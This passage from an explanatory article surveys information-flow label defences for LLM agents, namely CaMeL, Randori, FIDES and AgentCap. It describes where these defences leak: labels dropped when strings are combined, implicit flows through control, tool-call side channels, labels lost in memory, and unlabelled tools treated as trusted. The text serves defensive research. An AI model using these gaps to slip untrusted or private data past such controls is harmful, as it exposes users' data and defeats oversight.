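A label protects data only while every program that handles the data preserves the label. Garby and colleagues found gaps even inside CaMeL's interpreter. For example, when the interpreter inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, it treated the result as trusted. It could also lose track of a secret that determined whether a step ran, because it changed labels only when the step did run. Garby and colleagues designed Randori's programming language to rule out such faults, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it does. The proof still assumes that developers label each source correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

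Costa and colleagues deliberately left a related gap in FIDES. The system controls where data goes, but someone who can see which tools an agent calls might infer something about the private data that led to those calls. The researchers accepted this risk because closing the gap would require blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

Greater problems arise when data leaves the system and returns. AgentCap does not yet preserve labels in an agent's long-term memory or between sessions. If an agent saved the stranger's address as Bob's on Monday, the address might have no label on Tuesday. Microsoft's version of FIDES treats data from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. This default makes FIDES easier to add to an existing agent, but if a developer forgets to label a tool, data from that tool is unprotected. Microsoft is considering the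 opposite default.

Files on a personal computer are especially hard to label. When Maya saves an invoice from an email, the operating system normally records her account as the file's owner, as it does for a letter she wrote herself. A local tool server that relied on ownership would label both as trusted. If it labeled every file as untrusted instead, an agent could not act on Maya's own notes without asking her. To distinguish her writing from other people's, the server would need a record of who wrote each file, made when the file arrived and kept with every later copy.
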